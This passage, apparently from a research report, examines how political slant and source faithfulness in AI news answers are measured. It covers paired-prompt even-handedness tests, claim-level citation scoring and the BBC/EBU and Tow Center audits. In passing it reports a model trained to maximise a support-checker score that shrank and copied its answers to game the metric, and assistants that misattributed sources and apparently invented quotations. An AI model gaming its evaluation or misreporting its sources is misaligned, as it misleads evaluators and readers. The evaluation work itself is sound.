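OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues make up about 5.75% of American use of Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That rate is still low, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is 250,000 answers daily.

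The grader would probably penalise Answer A for asymmetric coverage. It might not penalise Answer B, because no axis deals directly with verbs of attribution, and loaded terms count most clearly when they echo the user's own slant. More importantly for news, OpenAI left web search out of the test, reasoning that separate systems retrieve and select the sources. The grader therefore had no articles to check an answer's emphasis against.

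### Comparing answers to opposite requests

A grader scoring a single answer needs some idea of what a fair answer looks like. Anthropic reduces that need with a method called paired prompts. The tester sends the model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy, and compares the answers. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a position.

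The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied three criteria. *Even-handedness* means that both requests get helpful answers with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. *Opposing perspectives* measures how often answers acknowledge the other side, and *refusals* measures how often the model declines a request.

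Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic considers the differences between these four very small. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores, so some of GPT-5's shortfall may come from this difference.

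To check the grader, Anthropic repeated part of the scoring with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 for 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Chance agreement inflates these figures because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

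In an appendix covering 250 prompts, Anthropic found that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer stated only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In others, one side's case was clearly better argued. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its very low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

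Anthropic's scores have since risen. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

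Anthropic's latest models scored 99% for even-handedness in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run website could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. In its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, two outside models judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to tell 90% from 99%. Repeating a single pair many times was more revealing. GPT-6 Luna declined to write a Republican's email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts, but declined to write the Democratic version in only 1 of 10.

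Scores on Anthropic's test are nearing the maximum, which makes it harder to separate good models from better ones. On 1,350 pairs, 94.9% corresponds to about 69 failures and 98.3% to about 23. The improvement between those two models also came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user, neither of which is a typical news question. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. A model could therefore gain several points without changing how it answers the resident who asks about rents.

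### Asking readers

Slant can also be measured by asking readers to judge it. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that for 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans rated the slant as stronger.

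When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should be abolished, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged this answer left-leaning. It fails because of its verdict and its omissions, much as Answers A and B do.

The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. A Google model's answer on the death penalty now included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that the states remain divided. Such answers contained more words like "balance", "complex" and "sides".

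That vocabulary is a weak point of the method. A developer who trained a model to seem more neutral might get one that tells the resident rent control is complex and needs careful consideration, without forecasting anything. GPT-5 made a similar mistake as a grader when it passed vague answers.

Hall warns that an answer can seem neutral but be wrong, or seem slanted but be correct, and that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which some users will see as a slant. The questions in the study mostly depended on values and could not be settled by facts, so readers' perceptions were a reasonable guide, but they would be a poorer guide to whether an answer about rents follows the evidence. Surveys this large are also too expensive to run regularly, and Hall does not think AI can yet predict readers' reactions accurately enough to replace them.

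### One company's models under different tests

Researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues and collected just over 148,000 texts, three for each combination of model, task and issue. They classed each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared it with what the political parties had said in the 2026 election campaign. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

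Grok's results vary with the test. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, American readers rated models from xAI, Grok's maker, the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies. In the Swedish study, Grok was the only model well outside the middle ground.

The results may differ because these researchers tested different versions of Grok, but they could also all be true of a single model. Paired prompts measure whether a model will argue either side's case equally well on request. They give little information about which position it takes when a user asks an open question. A model could write equally good essays on opposite sides of the immigration debate and still lean one way in its own analysis.

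### Whether a summary keeps the mix of views in its sources

None of these tests compares an answer with the articles behind it. For a news-answering system, that comparison is the natural one, since the answer is largely a summary of retrieved text. Let *p*ᵥ be the share of the sources that support view *v*, and *q*ᵥ the share of the summary's words about the views that go to *v*. The distance between the two is:

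*D* = ½ × the sum over all views of |*q*ᵥ − *p*ᵥ|

This is the total variation distance used earlier for citations, applied to views instead of outlets. It is 0 when the summary keeps the mix of views exactly.

Five of the six origins in the rent example make a forecast, and three of those predict a rise, so the shares are 0.6 for a rise and 0.4 for little change. In Answer A, 42 of the 49 forecast words are about a rise, a share of 0.86, so its distance is ½ × (0.26 + 0.26) = 0.26. In Answer B, 25 of the 44 forecast words are about a rise, a share of 0.57, so its distance is 0.03.

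If we count articles instead of origins, seven of the nine articles with a forecast predict a rise, a share of 0.78. Answer A's distance drops to 0.08 and Answer B's rises to 0.21. Answer A, the slanted one, now appears more balanced than Answer B because the baseline counts one economist five times. An auditor therefore has to trace copied forecasts to their origins before using this measure.

Answer B passes on *D* even with the right baseline. A second measure, viewpoint coverage, is the share of the sources' distinct points that the summary includes, and it detects part of what *D* misses. The forecasts contain at least five points: a 5% rise on new leases, higher opening rents as the reason, landlords selling up, a 12% rise, and little or no change. Answer A includes all five and scores 1, while Answer B includes only the first and last and scores 0.4.

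The coverage score depends on how finely the sources are divided into points. Counting the 5% figure and the reason for it as one point would change the score. The score also depends on who decides whether a point has been included. A grader may accept a passing mention that people who hold the view would consider a caricature. A stricter version has those people judge whether the answer represents them, which in the rent case would mean asking both tenants and landlords.

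Neither measure covers verbs or loaded terms. A tester can count emotive words with a word list, which would flag "jump" and "surge" in Answer A but would probably miss mild words like "edge up" and "explain". To catch those, the tester can remove the outlets' names, show the answer to readers and ask which forecast its author seems to believe.

A developer can also aim for neutrality directly, by giving the model a left-rated, a centrist and a right-rated article on the same event and asking for one neutral summary. If the model keeps only what all three contain, its summary of the rent articles will describe the cap in neutral wording but leave out every forecast, so it won't answer the resident's question. If the model also keeps the disputed claims and attributes them all in the same plain terms ("expects", "forecasts"), the summary will be longer and more useful.

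Including only the facts that all the outlets report can also create slant. Suppose some landlords have already put their flats up for sale, but only the right-rated outlet reports it. The summary would leave this out, which would favour supporters of the law. How often this happens would depend on which side's outlets report more facts that the others ignore, which will vary from story to story.

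### What the scores can hide

Scoring with paired prompts rewards symmetry, which is appropriate when a user asks for one side's best case. A student who has to defend the rent cap in a debate deserves the same help as one who has to attack it. But some of Anthropic's tasks ask what research supports a position, and research does not always support both sides equally. If one request asks for evidence that human activity is warming the climate and its partner asks for evidence that it isn't, presenting equally strong evidence in both answers would be false balance.

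Anthropic has a partial reply, since it lists factual accuracy among its ideal behaviours and the test concentrates on contested political topics. But none of the test's three scores measures accuracy. A developer could add prompt pairs on settled questions and apply the earlier test of whether the answers are equally plain. A model would then lose points for giving the climate sceptic as strong a case as the climate scientist.

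Two answers can also be symmetrical and still share a slant. If a model writes one essay for the rent law and one against it, and calls the law a "tenant protection" in both, the essays may match in depth and evidence but both use one side's preferred term. A tester could add a criterion for vocabulary, but only so many criteria are useful. Anthropic points out that almost no model would pass if both answers had to place "although" within the first ten words.

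The grader may also have a political slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that language models frequently label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised "Far Left" content more often than "Far Right" content (19.2% against 2.0%), but did badly on both. A grader that makes these errors might penalise a neutral answer for leaning left and miss an answer that leans far to the right. The task was to classify articles, so the same errors may not appear when a model compares two essays.

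High agreement between graders does not rule out a shared bias. Claude and GPT-5 learned from much of the same public text, and if both miss the same kind of slant, they will agree about the answers that contain it. Human graders agree less, possibly because their politics differ. If so, some of their disagreement is useful information.

A tester can easily check whether the grader favours a side by writing pairs of answers with equal and opposite slants, such as a version of Answer A and its exact reversal, and seeing whether the grader penalises both equally. If it consistently penalises one side more, the tester knows the direction and rough size of the error. People from both parties should check that the slants are equal, since the tester may be biased too.

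### Testing answers that draw on search

A test of a news-answering system would have to hold the articles constant. Otherwise, when two answers differ, the tester can't tell whether the model worded the same evidence differently or received different evidence. The tester can save the retrieved articles for each question, feed the same set to the system many times, and score the wording against that set. A second run with live search then shows how much slant the retrieval adds.

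With saved articles, the tester can also reverse the evidence instead of the request. In the original rent set, three origins predict a rise and two predict little change. In a mirrored set, three equally well-argued origins predict little change and two predict a rise. If the system gives 70% of its forecast words to a rise in the first set, it should give about 70% to little change in the second. If it gives little change only 50%, it tilts 20 points towards predicting a rise. The same comparison works for the opening sentence and for verbs such as "warns" and "claims".

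This avoids much of the problem of false balance, because the answer is supposed to be lopsided when the evidence is. The tester does not need to know whether 70% is the right share of space for the side with better evidence, only that the share should be the same whichever side that is.

In the mirrored set, the funder has to change along with the forecast, perhaps from landlords to a tenants' union. If the tester reverses only the forecast, a site that landlords fund now predicts little change, which goes against what its readers would expect and may deserve a different weight. Some evidence cannot be believably reversed. Nobody can write a sound set of articles in which climate science points the other way, so settled questions still need the separate test of accuracy.

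The scoring criteria would also need to cover whether an answer discloses who funds a source, which neither the five axes nor Anthropic's three criteria do. In the NewsGuard audit that Novaknown reported, chatbots almost never told readers that a site was partisan. An answer that omits this could be calm, free of opinions and fair to both parties in its wording, and still lead a voter to mistake campaign material for local reporting.

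In April 2026 Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the American midterms, using over 200 prompts in three wordings each, and recorded whether they searched the web. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. For the remaining answers, up to 8%, the models relied on what they already knew. These figures don't measure the slant of the answers.

Most of the published tests use national controversies such as immigration and the death penalty, on which models' training data contains many arguments from both sides. But Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Local coverage of these contests can be thin, so a model may have only two or three articles to work from, and one loaded verb then makes up a larger part of what the voter learns.

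## Whether the answer says what its sources say

An answer can slant a forecast with a loaded verb. It can also misreport the forecast, either by changing the economist's "could" to "will" or by crediting it to an outlet that never made it. Both kinds of misreporting are failures of faithfulness, the degree to which an answer says only what its sources support and attributes it correctly.

An answer can be faithful to its sources and still be false. If the council amended the rent law this morning and all ten articles describe the old version, an answer that repeats them accurately is wrong about the current law. A model can also make an answer unfaithful by adding a correct statement from its training that none of the articles contains.

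Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a citation that supports a statement and one that the model relied on when writing it. A model may write a sentence from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Most measures of faithfulness follow the same steps:

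1. Split the answer into claims that can each be right or wrong separately. Some testers simply use sentences.
2. Check whether any retrieved article supports each claim. The share that passes is the basic faithfulness score.
3. Check whether the articles cited for each claim support it. The share of claims that pass is the citation recall.
4. Check each citation separately. The share of citations that support the claim they are attached to is the citation precision.

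Here is an invented answer to the rent question, split into five claims.

| Claim | Articles cited | Support in any of the ten articles? | Support in the cited articles? | Good citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law caps yearly increases for sitting tenants | Local paper, right-rated outlet | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| An economist says rents on new leases will rise by 5% | Local paper | No, the economist said "could" | No | 0 of 1 |
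| The economist expects landlords to set opening rents higher | Local paper, statistics page | Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| One outlet expects landlords to sell up | Left-rated outlet | Yes, in the right-rated outlet | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most economists expect rent caps to shrink the housing supply | None | No | No | None given |

Three of the five claims have support somewhere, so the basic score is 0.6. Citation recall is 2/5, or 0.4, and citation precision is 3/6, or 0.5. Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number, *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which here is about 0.44.

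The basic score isn't enough, because it counts the fourth claim as supported even though the linked page contains nothing about landlords selling up. The last claim has no citation, so it doesn't affect precision. A system can therefore raise its precision by citing less.

The scores also depend on how finely the tester splits the answer. The tester could split the second claim into three: that an economist made a forecast about new leases, that the figure was 5%, and that the economist was certain. Two of those have support, so the basic score would rise from 3/5 to 5/7, or 0.71, without any change to the answer.

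Some test questions, though rarely those about news, come with a list of the documents that contain the evidence. Precision is the share of cited documents that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, scored a small model this way on 7,405 encyclopedia questions. Its average citation *F*₁, which combines precision and recall, was 72%, but it answered only 54% of the questions correctly, so it often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong.

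### Software that checks support

Checking claims by hand is slow, so large tests use a support checker, a model that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the claim counts as supported. The checker is often a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a claim as following from a text, contradicting it, or doing neither.

*From Articles to Premises* (2026) warns that these models can treat shared words as support. For example, "The economist dismissed predictions that rents would rise by 5%" contains every word of "rents would rise by 5%" but does not support it. The paper addresses this by combining the support score with a penalty for overlapping words.

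Copied sentences also score well because their sources nearly always do support them. In tests reported in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a checker marked sentences the models wrote themselves as unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences they copied. People who labeled a separate set of answers found errors in 12.2% of the models' own sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. Because people found the gap too, a lenient checker can't be its main cause.

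A model can therefore raise its score by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable. When Pham and colleagues trained one model to maximise the score, its answers shrank from an average of 74 words to 14. A tester can keep copying from inflating the score by scoring copied and original sentences separately. Copying also brings the source's loaded words into a news answer, often without quotation marks.

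Empty sentences get credit too, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Pham and colleagues, who give this example, run the checker again with only the question as evidence and remove any sentence that passes, because it adds nothing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a widely used scoring method also credits irrelevant and repeated claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on another set of questions.

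The same paper points out that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the checker's evidence doesn't contain it. As a result, changing the evidence affected scores more than changing the method under test. When the test is for faithfulness, "unsupported" is the right label for a true claim that isn't in the sources, but only if the checker has exactly the same text as the model. If the model was given the full agency story and the checker gets a 200-word excerpt, the checker will reject claims that the model took from the rest of the story.

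### Whether the model used the source it cites

A support checker compares two texts, so it can't detect post-rationalisation. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris, so the answer doesn't show whether the passage affected it. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the passage forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

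With passages altered like this, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer in 64% of 113 cases and its remembered answer in 31%. On a second set of questions, it followed the passage 94% of the time. The altered passages contained falsehoods, so answering from memory was arguably better. But a system that answers news questions has to follow its sources when they contradict its memory, because the news is often that something has changed.

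Estimates of how common post-rationalisation is vary widely. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations didn't reflect real reliance on the source. Khan and Bhuyan (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026) added a control to an existing method and put the figure at roughly one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more often.

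Another way to test reliance is to remove one source, generate the answer again and measure how much it changes. Faizan and Alharthi score the change as 0.8 times the difference in the answer's words plus 0.2 times the difference in its citations. In their worked example, a question about two film directors, removing one of the cited sources changed the answer little, while removing any one of seven uncited sources changed it more. Because the method sets its threshold so that about half of the sources count as influential, the exact number of influential sources means little.

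This test would fail on the rent question. Removing one of the five reprints leaves four copies of the same forecast, so the answer would hardly change. Each reprint would then appear to have no influence, even though the agency story might have shaped the whole answer. The tester has to remove all copies from the same origin together.

### The BBC and EBU study

The largest study of these errors in news answers is BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Some broadcasters added their own questions. 271 journalists evaluated 3,062 answers, and the main figures cover the 2,709 answers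 to the shared questions.

The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20%, and missing context 14%.

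ChatGPT used GPT-4o, Gemini used 2.5 Flash, and Copilot and Perplexity used default models that users could not choose. The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. Its last three rows come from the study's raw counts.

| Issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
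| Quotations, where the answer had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Excluding errors in quotations, Gemini made the fewest serious factual errors, but its sourcing was by far the worst. It linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers, and made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources in 54%. For example, it gave testers at the Canadian broadcaster CBC an explanation of what caused the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", with five links, none of them to CBC. Without Gemini, the study's overall sourcing figure falls from 31% to 18%, and the 45% figure to about 34%.

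Some of the answers clearly misrepresented their sources. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited an SRF article that described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. The claim is probably true, but the cited article suggests the opposite. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently invented two more. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

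The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), applies the word "misrepresent" to the full 45% of answers, including those that only lacked a link or some context. The word better fits the study's narrower finding that 15% of answers referring to a participating broadcaster's content gave a significantly inaccurate account of it.

The rates also depend heavily on the question, so a different set of 30 questions could have produced a quite different overall figure. For example, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue unrelated to sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

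### Change between the two rounds

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between that test and the 2025 one, the share of BBC-rated answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

Accuracy problems fell from 31% of 362 answers in the first round to 25% of 237 in the second. With samples this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

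The rounds differed in other ways. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which should have made improvement harder to show. But the organisers had to set the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which assistants handle badly. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

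### Tests of newer models

The BBC and EBU do not appear to have published a later round, so their figures describe assistants from mid-2025. Tests from 2026 cover newer models but measure somewhat different things.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested whether six chatbots with web search could find specific facts in the day's news. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked the chatbots a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote from that day's articles on six regional BBC services.

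| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The best systems lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy when the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89 to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

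More than 70% of the errors occurred because the system retrieved the wrong article or none. Once a model had the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. For single facts, misreading a source seems to be a much smaller problem than failing to find it. But the answers were names, dates, figures or quotations, so the questions didn't test whether a summary kept the word "could" or credited a forecast to the right economist.

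Models that had scored between 88% and 96% fell to between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable one accepted invented facts 64% of the time.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a longer series of tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and on the more sensitive civic topics none repeated the central piece of misinformation. However, the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current and attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Several also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Such an answer is unfaithful to its source if, for example, the source limited the rule to England.

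### Broadcasters as judges

The companies that make these assistants could fairly object that broadcasters with a stake in the results graded the answers in the BBC/EBU study. In the study, the broadcasters call for more control over how assistants use their content and greater prominence for public media. CBC and Radio-Canada, which both took part, belong to an organisation that is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

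The study's design may also have caused some of the errors it counted. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. BBC/EBU acknowledge that this may explain why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Gemini's 72% could therefore be well above the rate its users would have seen.

The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, did not choose questions for their difficulty, and did not mark answers down for using other outlets. Each broadcaster checked the evidence for every significant issue, and a central team checked the data again. Hiding the names prevents favouritism between assistants, but not bias from a general hostility to AI.

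The conflict of interest matters more for some criteria than for others. Anyone can check whether a quotation appears in the cited article, but assessing context and editorial comment takes more judgement. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive", which another evaluator might have accepted. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets of evaluations, and differences in strictness probably explain part of that range.

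A larger gap is that nobody applied the same criteria to a human-written summary or to the broadcasters' own articles. The study shows that assistants make many errors, but not how many more they make than a journalist summarising the same articles in a hurry. Suzgun and colleagues, who don't work for a publisher, report better results, but they used newer models and narrower questions, so the difference is weak evidence that the broadcasters were too harsh.

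### Finding the right article

A citation should lead to the article that the information came from. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested this for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

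The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

Several tools linked to a copy on a site such as Yahoo News instead of the original, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. Other deals seemed to help little with identifying articles. ChatGPT identified only one of ten from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner is an OpenAI partner. A copy may support every word of an answer, so a support checker would accept the link, but linking to it hides where the report came from and makes it look like another outlet's work.

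People rarely paste an excerpt into a chatbot and ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, so the tools sometimes should have replied that they could not find the article, but they seldom did. The test is weak evidence of how accurately the tools would have summarised the articles, and all eight have changed a great deal since.

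### Links and named outlets

A correct link informs only readers who look at it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest learn who reported a story only if the text names the outlet.

Bridgman and Owen, at McGill University, measured separately how often AI answers linked to Canadian news sources and how often they named them. In late February 2026 they asked four of the AI companies' cheaper models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5) about the topics of 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. Web search was on, and the questions did not ask for citations. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, between 1% and 16% of answers mentioned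 the outlet that had published the article.

An audit that counts links can rank systems in the opposite order from one that counts named sources. Gemini linked to Canadian news sites most often, in 69% of answers, and named a Canadian source least often, in 2%. ChatGPT linked least often, in 29%, and named one most often, in 54%.

When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is a design choice, not a technical problem. They are probably right, but this comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the models only had to repeat a name from the question. In a small pilot, the companies' stronger models did not name sources at a significantly different rate.

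The models credited sources even less when they answered from memory. With web search off, their answers showed at least some knowledge of 74% of the Canadian stories from before their training ended, and 92% of those answers mentioned no source. A faithfulness score can't apply to such an answer because there is no source to compare it with.

The study also shows that software can code how answers cite their sources more reliably than whether the answers are accurate. When two models coded the same answers, their agreement was 0.85 on citation but only about 0.5 on accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

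### Faithful answers that mislead

Suppose a system answers the rent question like this:

*"A housing economist told a news agency that rents on new leases could rise by 5%, because landlords will set opening rents higher. Another outlet expects landlords to sell up and rents to climb. A site funded by landlords predicts a rise of 12%."*

The sources support every claim in the answer, and each claim keeps its source's degree of certainty and has the right attribution. If the links are also right, citation precision and recall are both 1. A reader will still conclude that all the forecasters expect a rise, because the answer leaves out the two outlets that expect little or no change.

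One remedy is to measure omissions as well. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) does this for AI briefings on motor races, which it checks against the cars' telemetry. If only precision counts, a model that omits most of the facts can get a perfect score, so the paper also measures the share of relevant facts that the briefing states correctly. A race leaves a nearly complete record of what happened, but for a news question somebody has to draw up the list of relevant facts.

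Even with a good list of points, coverage ignores which side the missing points support. The answer about rent forecasts includes four of the five points counted earlier, so its coverage is 0.8 and its *F*₁ is 0.89. An answer that left out the 12% forecast instead would get the same scores but mislead readers far less. The distance between the mix of views in an answer and the mix in its sources, defined earlier for slant, does reflect the omission. It is 0.4 here because all the answer's words about forecasts describe a rise, while two of the five origins with a forecast expect little or no change.

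In one case from the BBC/EBU study, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events" of 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters, had enough information to study 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. A careful checker could reject ChatGPT's sentence because researchers had analyzed only 29 events, not 219. If the sentence had said "recorded" instead of "analyzed", every part of it would match the source, but readers would still come away with 11% of recorded events instead of 86% of those studied.

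Strict scoring can even discourage balance. An answer to the resident's rent question might open with "Forecasts differ", which is accurate and includes what the selective answer leaves out. But no single article supports that sentence, because each gives only its own forecast. A checker that compares claims with one passage at a time will mark it as unsupported but pass all three sentences of the misleading answer. To avoid this, the tester has to check such a claim against all the cited articles together.

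## Building and training systems to treat sources evenly

A developer can adjust the pages the system searches, the articles that reach the model, the model's instructions, and its training. The first two limit the others, because no instruction can make a model use an article it never received.

### A curated collection or the open web

The most direct way to control a system's sources is to have people choose them in advance. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* compares this approach with open web search. Researchers at the University of Iceland ran the comparison before the country's referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The university runs Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent website that answers questions about the EU.

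The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice. In one mode, the model drew on about 670 expert-written articles that Evrópuvefur's editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They marked each on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

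| | Curated collection | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The comparison in the second row is not fair, because reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and in their comments reviewers complained most often about partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Two reviewers seldom checked the same answer, so most flags reflect one person's judgement. The researchers also acknowledge that reviewers who study the EU may favour it.

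When the curated collection lacked an answer, the model's response usually stated this. Much of the gap in coverage arose because nobody had updated the collection since 2013. A curated collection for news would fall behind within hours, so editors would have to add to it all day.

Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question and stayed within its scope about as often as those without one. An editor who checks only an answer's text will therefore miss many bad sources.

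The researchers also used a national survey to work out who reads the Icelandic outlets that the web answers cited. They subtracted each outlet's share of left-leaning readers from its share of right-leaning ones and averaged the results over 153 citations. The average was +0.17, compared with about zero for the population. None of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, which is the country's most widely used news source and the one the public rates as most politically independent.

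A second experiment makes that absence hard to explain. The researchers put the same questions to the same model and search tool, once with the list of trusted sites and once without it. RÚV received 50 citations both times, and the cited outlets' readers matched the population politically. The only differences from the main test that the researchers know of are that the model gave its citations in a structured format and that the runs took place a few days apart. A block on RÚV's pages or a consistent bias against RÚV in the model would probably have affected both experiments.

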